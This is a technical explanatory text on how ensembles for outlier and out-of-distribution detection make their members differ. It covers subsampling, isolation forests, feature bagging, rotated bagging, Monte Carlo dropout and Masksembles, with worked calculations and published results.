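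What the average does is easiest to see for $k = 1$. Let $d_1, d_2, d_3, \dots$ be the distances from a point to its nearest, second-nearest and third-nearest neighbours in the full data, and so on. If each neighbour has a probability $f$ of being in the subsample, the $j$-th is the nearest one left with probability $f(1-f)^{j-1}$. Over very many subsamples, the average score is therefore almost exactly

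$$f d_1 + f(1-f)d_2 + f(1-f)^2 d_3 + \dots$$

When each member uses 10% of the data, the weights are 0.10, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and the average rank of the neighbour used is ten. The ensemble's score is thus a smoothed distance to a wide group of neighbours, and it depends less on the chance position of any one. Together, the members still use the whole dataset. Both candidates contribute here, because the small sample brings in more distant neighbours and the averaging smooths over them.

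The best value of $k$ is hard to choose without labels. Aggarwal, in *Ensemble-Centric Evaluation of Outlier Detection Algorithms*, recommends varying the subsample size at random while keeping $k$ fixed. With $k = 5$, the neighbours make up 10% of a sample of 50 points and 0.5% of a sample of 1,000, so the ensemble in effect averages over many values of $k$. The distances must be put on a common scale before averaging, because smaller samples produce larger distances.

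Small samples can work well despite the doubts about the explanation. *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling* (Sugiyama and Borgwardt, 2013) compared distance-based detectors on many datasets and found that a simple sampling-based detector was both faster and more accurate than the leading alternatives.

### Why isolation forests use small samples

An isolation forest is an ensemble of trees designed for outlier detection, and it relies on small subsamples by default. Each tree picks a feature at random and cuts the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It then cuts each part again in the same way until every point is alone. Outliers usually need fewer cuts than points in a crowd. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, give the score as

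$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(m)},$$

where $E[h(x)]$ is the average number of cuts needed to isolate $x$ over all the trees and $c(m)$ is the number expected for an average point in a sample of $m$ points. The latter is $c(m) = 2H(m-1) - 2(m-1)/m$, where $H(i)$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/i$. For 256 points, $c$ is about 10.2. A point that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs only 5 scores 0.71.

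*Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021) reports that the original recommendation for isolation forests was 100 trees, each trained on 256 points drawn without replacement. With a dataset of 100,000 points, two such trees share less than one training point on average. But the random cuts would make the trees differ even if they all had the same data, so diversity is not the main reason for keeping the samples small.

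The usual reason for subsampling is to reduce two problems, masking and swamping. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) defines masking as several anomalies concealing one another, and swamping as mistaking normal points for anomalies. Masking occurs because a tree has to separate grouped anomalies from each other as well as from the normal data. Swamping is likely when normal points lie close to the anomalies, because the tree then needs extra cuts to separate them. The anomalies' scores fall towards those of ordinary points, so a threshold low enough to catch the anomalies also flags normal points. Subsampling leaves fewer points in both the group of anomalies and the normal data around it.

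A rough calculation shows how much masking depends on the sample size. Suppose 30 of 1,000 points form a tight group of anomalies, and a tree needs two cuts on average to separate the group from everything else. If $g$ members of the group are in the sample, isolating one of them takes about $c(g)$ further cuts. A lone outlier that is equally far from the normal data needs only the first two. The scores are then approximately as follows, while an average point scores 0.5 in every row:

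| Points per tree | Group members in the sample | Score of a group member | Score of a lone outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Smaller samples make the group easier to detect but the lone outlier harder. Normal points take more cuts to isolate as the sample grows, while the lone outlier still takes only two, so the outlier stands out more in a large sample.

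Experiments have found both effects. *PIDForest* (2019) tested an isolation forest on 1,000 artificial points in ten dimensions. Of these, 970 were random and mostly unique, while the anomalies were repeated points. The forest detected the anomalies when its samples were small but did worse as the samples grew. In *Improved Anomaly Detection by Using the Attention-Based Isolation Forest* (2022), a forest of 150 trees performed worse on one synthetic dataset once the training data exceeded a certain size. The paper also links this decline to swamping and masking.

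But *RIFT* (2026), which tests a related tree-based detector with 100 trees, reports that larger samples improved the AUROC on most of its benchmark datasets. Smaller samples were better on a few, including one of mammography data, where the likely cause was again masking by dense clusters of anomalies. Aggarwal and Sathe had already warned against generalising from such cases. They point out that the early evidence that isolation forests do better with small samples came from one artificial data generator, and that nobody can predict the data size at which masking or swamping will begin. They suspect that this evidence also inspired the claims of Zimek and colleagues. The default of 256 points is therefore a reasonable compromise that keeps the amount of computation low, but it isn't the best size for every dataset.

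Another detector, iNNE, combines isolation with nearest neighbours. As Cao and colleagues describe it, each member draws a small subsample without replacement and surrounds every sampled point with a ball that reaches to its nearest neighbour in the subsample. An input outside all the balls gets the maximum score of 1. For an input inside a ball, the member divides the radius of the ball around the centre's nearest neighbour by the radius of the ball itself, then subtracts the result from 1. If these radii are 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 0.2. With only a few balls, one member represents the data very coarsely, and many normal inputs may fall outside by chance. Other members have balls in different places because their subsamples differ, so the average over members is much finer.

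Averaging over subsamples does not help when every member has the same weakness. Aggarwal tested isolation forests on normal data spread over the surface of a ball, with one outlier at the centre. Random cuts tend to isolate points at the edges of the data first, so the central point looks ordinary in most trees. The forest did worse as the number of dimensions rose, even though its trees used subsamples of varying sizes.

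## How does feature bagging make members differ?

If one sensor separates normal operation from faults better than the rest, nearly all members of a sample-bagged ensemble may rely on it. Feature bagging prevents this by giving each member a random subset of the features, so members without that sensor have to use other features to separate the classes.

Feature bagging began with decision trees. A tree that keeps splitting until it fits its training data perfectly often does worse on new data, so engineers used to prune such trees. *Random Decision Forests* (Ho, 1995) proposed instead growing many full trees, each on a different random selection of features. *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests* (Ho, 1998) develops the idea. Each tree learns from all the training examples but only some of the features, and the forest averages the trees' class probabilities.

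A tree gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in features outside its subset. Ho sees this as the reason the trees generalise differently, and it can also make them disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a reading matches a normal training example on fifteen sensors but is far too high on sensor A. Every tree without sensor A classifies the reading as normal, as it does the training example, but trees that use sensor A may classify it as a fault.

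Feature bagging can also change nearest-neighbour classifiers, which sample bagging barely affects. Removing half the features changes all the distances, and often changes which example is nearest.

### One subset per tree or a new one at every split

A random forest also restricts the features, but it draws a new random subset at every split. In *Random Forests*, Breiman mentions Ho's method as a predecessor. Ho had already tried both versions.

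Drawing one feature subset per tree limits a tree's access to a given feature more than drawing a new subset at every split. Suppose each subset contains half the features. With one subset per tree, sensor A is missing from the whole tree with probability 0.5. With a new subset at every split, it is missing from three successive splits with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. Random forests draw a new subset at every split, so their trees can usually use a strong feature eventually, which tends to make the trees more alike.

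Ho measured how often two trees in a forest chose the same class for a test input. These are the average percentages, with half the features available in both feature-sampling methods:

| Dataset | Features | One subset per tree | New subset at every split | Bootstrap samples, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 180 | 75.4 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Letters | 16 | 66.0 | 73.8 | 82.0 |
| Satellite images | 36 | 82.3 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
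| Space shuttle | 9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The middle column of percentages comes from a separate experiment with 50 trees instead of 100, so small differences mean little. On the DNA and letter data, though, trees with fixed subsets clearly agreed least. Forests of these trees were also more accurate than the bootstrap forests, even though the individual bootstrap trees were sometimes more accurate.

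Low agreement among trees did not guarantee an accurate forest. Ho also tried trees that split the DNA data by clustering similar examples without using their labels. These trees agreed on 53% of test inputs, but their forest was less accurate than one whose trees agreed on 88%, because the individual trees were worse.

All these figures are for familiar inputs. Ho deliberately avoided measuring agreement on random points far from the data, where class boundaries are arbitrary and agreement could be much lower. A detector based on disagreement needs low agreement on such points, but Ho's experiments do not show whether feature bagging produces it.

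### Feature bagging for outlier detection

In *Feature Bagging for Outlier Detection*, Lazarevic and Kumar (2005) ran unsupervised detectors on random subsets of the features. In *Outlier Ensembles*, Aggarwal (2013) calls their work the first formal description of an outlier ensemble. Earlier researchers had combined detectors without recognising the general method, for instance by running the local outlier factor with several neighbourhood sizes and keeping the highest score.

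For a dataset with $d$ features, each member of Lazarevic and Kumar's ensemble works as follows:

1. Draw a random whole number $r$ between $d/2$ (rounded down if necessary) and $d-1$.
2. Pick $r$ different features at random.
3. Compute the local outlier factor of every point using only those features.

With 16 features, $r$ lies between 8 and 15 and averages 11.5, so the probability that a member has any given feature is about 0.72. *Random Subspace Mixture Models for Interpretable Anomaly Detection* (2021) points out that the procedure can draw the same subset twice and doesn't balance how often each feature appears. In an ensemble of ten members, one feature could easily appear in nine subsets and another in five.

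Lazarevic and Kumar proposed two ways to merge the results. The cumulative-sum method adds up each point's scores, which gives the same ranking as averaging them. The breadth-first method uses only ranks. It lists the top-ranked point of every member, then every member's second-ranked point, and so on, skipping points already on the list. Suppose three members give three points these scores:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum |
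|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point P | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Point Q | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Point R | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

The cumulative sum ranks Q first because all three members score it as somewhat unusual. Breadth-first merging gives the order P, Q, R because each point ranks first for one member. This order depends on which member is read first, so starting with member 3 would put R at the top. Breadth-first merging favours a point that stands out in a single subset, but it produces only a ranking. An engineer who wants to apply a threshold to new readings needs a score, such as the cumulative sum.

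Distances from different members are not directly comparable, because they grow with the number of features. If the features are independent and have equal variance, a typical distance is about 1.4 times as large with 15 features as with 8. The local outlier factor mostly avoids this problem because it is a ratio. *Class FeatureBagging*, from the data-mining library ELKI, supports only this detector, on the grounds that different detectors have incompatible score ranges. The textbook chapter *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection*, however, reports that feature bagging also works with the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours, and recommends standardising each member's scores before combining them.

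Lazarevic and Kumar tested their method on several synthetic and real datasets and reported "non-trivial improvements" over the local outlier factor applied to all features. According to *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection*, the improvement was consistent across many of the real datasets, and the method also reduced the harm from irrelevant features in the experiments.

Some of the evidence comes from a dataset in which only six of the 148 patients count as outliers, according to LMU's *Lymphography* page. If just one of those six moves from the middle of the normal patients' ranking to the top, the AUROC rises by 0.5/6, or about 0.08. LMU also notes that Lazarevic and Kumar name classes 2 and 4 as the outliers, although their results suggest that they used classes 1 and 4.

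### How irrelevant features hide an outlier

The main argument for feature bagging in outlier detection is that an outlier may be unusual in only a few features, while random variation in the others hides it. *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* gives the example of an aircraft that has undergone thousands of tests. A fault may affect only a few results, so a distance computed from all the results consists mostly of harmless noise.

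Suppose a machine has 16 independent sensors whose normal readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fault raises sensor A to 4 and leaves the others alone. Two normal readings have an expected squared difference of 2 on each sensor, or 32 in total. A faulty and a normal reading have an expected squared difference of 17 on sensor A and 30 on the other fifteen, or 47 in total. If a detector drops some of the other sensors, the gap of 15 stays the same but the noise shrinks, because the squared distance between two normal readings on $r$ sensors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8r}$.

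| Sensors used, including A | Normal to normal | Faulty to normal | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 47 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 16 | 31 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 19 | 3.8 |

Different outliers may stand out in different features, so no single selection of features suits them all. Feature bagging uses many random subsets, which gives each outlier a chance to stand out in some of them. An analyst who already knew that sensor A mattered could use fewer sensors instead.

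Averaging over feature subsets does not by itself produce a benefit. Averaging the squared distance between two readings over all subsets of $r$ of the $d$ features gives exactly $r/d$ times the squared distance on all the features, because each feature appears in a fraction $r/d$ of the subsets. If members only averaged squared distances between fixed pairs of points, feature bagging would just rescale those distances.

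The benefit must come from a step that each member carries out separately, most importantly the search for neighbours. Suppose the sensors' readings are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, and two readings match on a sensor if they differ by at most a tenth of its range. For a reading away from the edges, another reading matches on one sensor with probability 0.2. Among 1,000 readings, about 40 then match it on two given sensors and 1.6 on four, but only 0.003 on eight and practically none on sixteen. A faulty reading is therefore more conspicuous in a small subset of sensors, where normal readings have close neighbours and it does not, than in a large subset, where hardly any reading has a close neighbour.

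This suggests that Lazarevic and Kumar's subsets, which contain at least half the features, are rather large for the purpose. They also tend to keep the same proportion of irrelevant features as the full dataset. If 12 of 16 features are irrelevant, a random subset of eight contains six of them on average and never fewer than four. The calculation exaggerates the difficulty for most real machines, though, because their sensor readings partly move together, which makes matches more common.

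### What members miss

Smaller subsets remove more noise, but they also remove more of the features that reveal faults. If each member has 8 of 16 features, it has a 0.5 probability of lacking any given feature, and so of missing a fault visible only in that feature.

The loss is greater when the fault shows only in the relation between two features. *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* describes a 20-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. Neither the age nor the diagnosis is rare in the data, but the combination is. A machine might have two thermometers that normally agree, and a fault might make one read 5 degrees and the other 9, both of which are common temperatures. A member can detect this only if it has both thermometers. It has the first with probability 8/16. Given that, seven of its other places remain for the 15 other features, so it also has the second with probability 7/15:

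$$\frac{8}{16}\times\frac{7}{15} \approx 0.23.$$

With 14 features per member, the probability is (14/16) × (13/15), or about 0.76. With Lazarevic and Kumar's random subset sizes, it averages about 0.53.

To see what this does to an ensemble's output, suppose that a member gives a probability of a fault of 0.90 if it has the necessary features and 0.02 if it does not. In a large ensemble, the results are as follows:

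| Where the fault shows | Features per member | Share of members that detect it | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 8 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| One feature | 14 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Relation between two features | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Relation between two features | 14 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

A single classifier with all 16 features would output 0.90 under the same assumption, so feature bagging lowers the mean in this example. It also spreads the members' outputs widely, which a detector based on disagreement can use. The lower mean may not matter at the threshold of 0.08 from the five-member example, since all four means exceed it. At a threshold of 0.5, however, both ensembles with eight features per member would miss the fault.

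The same dilution affects unsupervised detectors. If the fault has a local outlier factor of 3 in the 23% of subsets that reveal it and 1 in the rest, its average is 1.47. Aggarwal suggests taking the highest score instead of the average, since most members may miss a difficult outlier. The usual objection is that the maximum of many scores is likely to be high by chance. This raises every point's score, so Aggarwal argues that the ranking remains reliable. But chance raises some normal points' scores more than others, and a faint outlier can be hard to distinguish from them.

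Another remedy is to choose the subsets deliberately. HiCS (high-contrast subspaces) looks for groups of features that depend on each other, such as age and Alzheimer's disease, and runs the local outlier factor on those groups. *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* reports that HiCS did better than feature bagging in its developers' experiments. However, the search takes a lot of computation. *A Non-Parametric Subspace Analysis Approach with Application to Anomaly Detection Ensembles* (2021) notes that HiCS can produce thousands of subsets, which makes the ensemble too slow to train, and that keeping an arbitrary few of them may hurt detection.

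### Few features and correlated features

Feature bagging can draw few different subsets when a dataset has few features. With four features, Lazarevic and Kumar's procedure can draw only ten, so in an ensemble of 25, at least 15 members must reuse an earlier member's subset. With 16 features, it can draw 39,202. Leaving out a feature also removes a larger share of the information when there are only four. An engineer can limit that loss by giving every member three of the four features, but then any two members share at least two of their three.

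Ho found the same weakness in decision forests. On the shuttle data, which have nine features, the forest was hardly better than a single tree. Across 14 further comparisons, random subspaces did best on datasets with many features and many examples, and had no advantage on small datasets with eight or nine features. If a subset has too few features, two examples from different classes may become identical, and no tree can then separate them.

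Ho's solution was to add sums, differences or products of pairs of features. This could also help detect faults that show only in the relation between two sensors. If the difference between two thermometers is itself a feature, a member with half the features has a 0.5 probability of getting it, compared with 0.23 for getting both thermometers. But 16 sensors have 120 pairwise differences, and most of them may be irrelevant, which would bring back the noise that feature bagging is supposed to reduce.

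Strong correlation between features makes it safer to drop some of them. If three sensors measure nearly the same thing and a fault affects all three, a member with 8 of 16 features lacks all three with probability 0.1, compared with 0.5 if only one sensor registers the fault. Ho likewise expected the method to work best on data with redundant features, such as images. But members with different subsets may still have almost the same information, so they differ less and their errors are more correlated.

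Correlation also affects how many members can detect a conflict between sensors. If all 16 sensors rise and fall with the machine's load, a wrong value on sensor A conflicts with every other sensor. A member can then detect the conflict if it has sensor A and any one of the others, and a member with eight features does so with probability 0.5. The figure of 0.23 applies when only one other sensor can expose the fault.

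### Rotated bagging

Feature bagging needs fairly large subsets because a member can't use the features it drops. The probability that a member sees both features in a given pair is 0.05 when it gets four of 16 features, and 0.004 when it gets seven of 100. Rotated bagging, which Aggarwal and Sathe proposed in 2015, avoids dropping features by giving each member a few random mixtures of all of them.

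The mixtures are projections onto random directions. With two features, the direction (0.6, 0.8) turns the reading (1, 2) into the single number 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Features in different units need a common scale first, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate. As *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* describes the method, each member then works as follows:

1. Set the number of directions to $r = 2 + \lceil \sqrt{d}/2 \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives 4 directions for 16 features and 7 for 100.
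2. Fill a table of $d$ rows and $r$ columns with random numbers between −1 and 1.
3. Adjust the columns one after another so that they are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Each column is now a direction.
4. Project every point onto the $r$ directions.
5. Run an ordinary outlier detector on the projected data and standardise its scores.

The ensemble takes each point's average or maximum score over the members.

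Rotated bagging is meant for data that lie close to a slanted line or plane in the space of all the features. For example, the normal readings of the machine whose 16 sensors all follow its load lie near a line. They still lie near a line after being projected onto four directions, and a reading far from the original line almost always stays off the projected one. Almost every member can therefore detect a wrong value on sensor A. If each member instead received four of the 16 sensors, only a quarter of the members would have sensor A.

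The advantage is less clear when the sensors are independent. A random projection from 16 features to four keeps, on average, a quarter of any squared distance. In the earlier example, where a fault raised sensor A to 4, the projection shrinks the average gap between faulty and normal readings from 15 to 3.75, or about 0.7 standard deviations of the squared distance between projected normal readings. With subsets of four features, the gap is 2.7 standard deviations in the quarter of members that have sensor A and zero in the rest, which also averages about 0.7. Rotation spreads the same signal over all the members, so a detector that takes the maximum across members might do better with the feature subsets.

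Rotation also mixes irrelevant features into every direction. If only two thermometers are closely related and the other fourteen sensors vary independently, the noise from those fourteen obscures the relation in every member. *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* reports that rotated bagging improved on feature bagging in Aggarwal and Sathe's experiments. It also says that no existing method, whether it uses all the features or subsets, solves the case of datasets with thousands of features, where many are weakly relevant and even more are irrelevant.

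## How does dropout make members differ?

Feature bagging withholds some inputs from each member, while dropout switches off random units inside a single neural network.

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. For every training example, the algorithm switches off each unit with probability $p$, the dropout rate, by setting its output to zero. A common version also divides the outputs of the remaining units by $1-p$ to keep the total signal the same on average. The random pattern of active and inactive units is called the mask. Because any unit may be missing, training favours weights that do not depend on one particular combination of units. After training, engineers normally switch all units back on.

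Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on when the network makes predictions. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, has four steps:

1. Draw a random mask.
2. Run the input through the network with that mask and record the output.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh masks until there are $T$ outputs.
4. Treat these outputs as an ensemble, with their mean as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

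The method does not change the network, so it works on any network already trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. A detector that scores the spread of the outputs may need more passes. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 10 passes is typically off by about 24%, compared with about 7% for 100 passes.

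### The Bayesian reading

Gal and Ghahramani justify the method with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian assigns a probability to every possible set of weights instead of picking the best one. The probability depends on how plausible the set was before training (the prior) and how well it fits the data. Together, these probabilities form the posterior distribution, which is an infinitely large ensemble, much like a Gaussian process.

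Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so Gal and Ghahramani replace it with a simpler distribution. It keeps all of a unit's outgoing weights at their learned values with probability $1-p$ and sets them all to zero with probability $p$, so drawing a network from it is the same as drawing a dropout mask. They show that ordinary dropout training, with the usual penalty on large weights, in effect minimises the difference between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process (a stack of Gaussian processes).

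The argument assumes a particular prior, and the penalty on large weights has to match that prior, the noise in the data and the number of examples. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that the simple distribution can resemble the posterior. Training finds the best distribution of its type, but even that may be a poor approximation. If two very different sets of weights explain the data equally well, a dropout ensemble varies around only one of them, whereas separately trained networks might find both.

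Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier measurements, then used the networks to predict the later ones. All the networks predicted badly, but with ReLU units the spread of the predictions grew with distance from the training data, which was a useful sign that they were unreliable. With tanh units, whose outputs level off, the spread stayed bounded.

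### A formula for the spread

Consider an output that adds up contributions from the units in the last hidden layer. With dropout off, unit $i$ contributes $c_i$, which is its activation multiplied by its weight. With dropout on, the output is

$$\hat y = \sum_i \frac{z_i}{1-p}\,c_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. The mean of $z_i/(1-p)$ is 1, so the average output equals the output with dropout off. The variance of $z_i$ is $p(1-p)$, and dividing $z_i$ by $1-p$ divides its variance by $(1-p)^2$, which leaves $p/(1-p)$. The units switch off independently, so their variances add up:

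$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat y) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

Masks in earlier layers would add further variation, which this formula leaves out.

Suppose 100 units contribute 0.02 each. The output is 2, and the squares of the contributions sum to 0.04. With a dropout rate of 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.084, or about 4% of the output. With a rate of 0.5, it is 0.2, or 10%.

Equal contributions give the smallest possible spread for a given total. If 50 units contribute 0.20 each and the other 50 contribute −0.16 each, the output is still 2, but the standard deviation at a rate of 0.15 is 0.76, nine times as large. Dropout members therefore disagree strongly when large contributions nearly cancel. An unfamiliar input could cause this by activating units that are rarely active together, and the disagreement could then be used to detect the input. But the spread can also be large simply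 because the activations are large. This fits the carbon dioxide test, since ReLU activations can keep growing as an input moves away from the data, while tanh activations are bounded.

The formula limits how much members can disagree about intermediate-severity faults. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each squared contribution is a convex function of the input, so its value halfway between two inputs is at most the average of its values at those inputs. The variance is a sum of such functions, so it is convex too. If the standard deviation is 0.084 for both a normal reading and a severe fault, it cannot exceed 0.084 for any reading on the straight line between them, even though the training data contain no readings there. Networks with more hidden layers can exceed this limit, but they are not guaranteed to.

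Converting the output to a probability helps a little. If the output is the logarithm of the odds of a fault, an output of 2 means a probability of 0.88 and an output of 0 means 0.50. The conversion is steepest at 0, where a standard deviation of 0.084 in the output becomes about 0.021 in probability, compared with 0.009 at an output of 2 or −2. A mild fault near the boundary can therefore produce more disagreement than a normal reading, but its mean probability of 0.50 would already have distinguished it from a normal reading.

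### Why the members stay alike

All members of a dropout ensemble use the same weights, so a unit that is active in two members has identical weights in both. At a dropout rate of 0.15, about 74% of the units that are active in at least one of two members are active in both. Even at a rate of 0.5, a third are.

Training the members together makes them still more alike. Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that each unit has to work with every possible set of partners, because the masks keep changing, and that this pushes all the masks towards the same prediction. A calculation for linear regression in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, shows the same pressure. The expected squared error of a randomly masked prediction is

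$$E\left[(y-\hat y)^2\right] = \left(y - E[\hat y]\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat y),$$

so training penalises the spread as well as the error of the mean. The penalty applies only to the training inputs. In principle that is what a detector needs, because it keeps disagreement low on familiar inputs without directly restricting it elsewhere. But since the weights are shared, reducing the spread on familiar inputs can reduce it on unfamiliar ones too.

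In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement in networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a quantity equivalent to mutual information. Disagreement between dropout members averaged 0.022 on familiar photographs and 0.122 on pictures of house numbers, compared with 0.037 and 0.277 for separately trained networks. The dropout members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones, but less than half as much as the separate networks did on the unfamiliar images.

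Shared weights also weaken the averaging argument. In the formula above, the average over many masks approaches the full network's output, so averaging removes only the noise the masks introduced. All members share any error in the learned weights, so more passes don't remove it. In networks with several layers, the average can differ from the full network's output, and Gal and Ghahramani got better predictions by averaging. Even so, dropout members have fewer independent errors to cancel than separately trained networks.

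Some researchers have tried to make the members more diverse by dropping whole blocks, channels or layers instead of single units, according to *VOLTA* (2026). But greater similarity between members does not always mean worse detection. In tests on brain recordings, *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found that dropout detected OOD inputs better than deep ensembles and every other method it compared.

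### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

Uncertainty due to a lack of data should fall as data accumulate. For example, taking 100 times as many independent noisy measurements cuts the standard error of their average to a tenth. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout's uncertainty need not fall in this way, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer restated the objection with a short proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Training minimises the average loss over the dataset, and copying every example 1,000 times leaves that average unchanged. The best weights therefore stay the same, and at a fixed dropout rate the spread of predictions across dropout masks stays the same too.

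Copied data are an artificial case, as Osband and colleagues admit. But they also analysed a simple linear model that estimates an average with $H$ units. In the notation used here, the standard deviation divided by the output is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)H}},$$

whatever the data and however strong the penalty on large weights.

The variance formula gives the same result for equal contributions, and it also shows how far the objection applies. It has no term for the number of examples, but more data can change the weights and therefore the contributions. Training can thus reduce the spread by making the contributions more equal, but not below the limit that Osband and colleagues found. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.15, an output of 2 has a standard deviation of at least 0.084 for any weights, even with unlimited data, unless part of the output comes from a constant that dropout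 doesn't affect. With 1,024 units, the limit falls from 4% of the output to 1.3%.

Osband and colleagues also trained a small network with two hidden layers on increasing amounts of data. The dropout spread did not settle as the data grew, while an ensemble trained on bootstrap samples gave much more sensible results. Their main concern is programs that learn by trial and error. One that chooses between two slot machines by drawing a random mask will keep choosing the worse machine some of the time, however long it plays.

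This problem affects a detector less, because extra spread that is equal on all inputs does not change their ranking. The more serious problem is that the spread depends on the activations, which may be larger for a familiar input than for an unfamiliar one.

The simplest reply to Osband's objection is to tune the dropout rate by training networks with several rates and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that a fixed rate is a problem and let training choose the rate. Because standard training methods need smooth changes, they replace each on-off switch with one that can take intermediate values, mostly close to 0 or 1. They also add a term that pushes the rate towards 0.5, but its influence fades as the number of examples grows.

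Gal and colleagues tested this on noisy points scattered around a straight line. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread shrank. The lower rates can explain only part of the reduction one would want, and any further reduction has to come from the weights. With the contributions held fixed, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 halves the standard deviation, whereas 1,000 times as much data would cut an ordinary standard error by a factor of about 32.

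The method also learned a dropout rate of almost zero for the input features in every test on a standard collection of regression datasets. Dropping input features at random resembles feature bagging, so training in effect turned feature bagging off on these datasets. However, the tests measured prediction on familiar data, not out-of-distribution detection.

*Deep Insights* proves that, in linear regression, the best dropout rate approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit, which answers the objection in that case. But it reports mixed results from choosing the rate this way. In one experiment, the training objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, although the network without dropout predicted new data better.

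Weights can also adapt to a fixed dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and found almost the same spread at the end of training. If the contributions had been equal in both networks, the formula would have given a 50% larger standard deviation at the higher rate.

### What dropout costs

Jin and colleagues, who included dropout in their tests on chiller faults, describe it as a way to approximate an ensemble of very many similar networks with little computation. Dropout saves training time and memory because a dropout ensemble of any size needs only one training run and one set of weights. Durasov and colleagues took 50 hours to train a single network on ImageNet, 80 hours for one with dropout and 200 hours for four separate networks.

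Tuning the dropout rate can cancel this saving, because trying five rates takes five training runs, as many as a deep ensemble of five networks. Learning the rate during training avoids the extra runs.

Dropout does not save computation at prediction time, because every mask needs its own pass. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) tested a version of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, that takes 0.56 billion multiply-and-add operations per pass (*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*). Four separate networks therefore need about 2.2 billion operations per image, and 20 dropout passes need about 11 billion. Running the passes in parallel saves time but not total computation, as Tangsali and colleagues point out for deep ensembles.

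Using dropout only in the last layers reduces computation, because the earlier layers need to run only once per input. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) includes this approach in its comparisons, with a dropout rate of 0.2 in the final part of the network and 20 passes. But all the members then receive the same features from the earlier layers, so if those layers make an unfamiliar image look like a familiar one, no mask in the last layers can correct the mistake.

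### Masksembles

Durasov and colleagues proposed Masksembles as a compromise between dropout and separate networks. It uses a few fixed masks in place of an endless supply of random ones:

1. Choose the number of masks $N$, the number of active units per mask $M$, and a scale $S$ that controls the overlap.
2. For each mask, make a list of $M \times S$ zeros and change $M$ of them, chosen at random, to ones.
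3. Delete any position that is zero in every mask.
4. During training, pick one of the masks at random for each example. To make a prediction, run the network once with each mask and combine the outputs.

Before the deletions, each mask uses a fraction $1/S$ of the positions. Two masks have about $1/S^2$ of the positions in common and together cover $2/S - 1/S^2$. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives an overlap of

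$$\frac{1}{2S-1}.$$

The masks are identical when $S=1$, overlap by a third when $S=2$ and by a fifth when $S=3$. When $S$ is very large, they hardly overlap and the members resemble separate networks. If there are very many masks, each occurs about once in training, and the method becomes ordinary dropout with a rate of $1-1/S$. The members can differ more when there are only a few masks, because each unit is then trained with only a few sets of other units.

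Reducing the overlap between members requires either a larger network or fewer units per member. Having fewer units may make each member less accurate.

Durasov and colleagues tested detection with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs. Each ensemble used four predictions per image, and they tuned the dropout rate to about 0.1.

| | One network | Dropout | Masksembles | Four separate networks |
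|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Training time (minutes) | 10 | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Stored weights (one network = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |

Masksembles matched the separate networks in less than half the training time. But its network was more than twice as large as the one with dropout, so lower overlap may not be the only reason for its advantage over dropout. Another Masksembles experiment has the same problem. Detection improved steadily as $S$ rose from 1 to 4, but each member kept the same number of units, so the whole network grew as the overlap fell.

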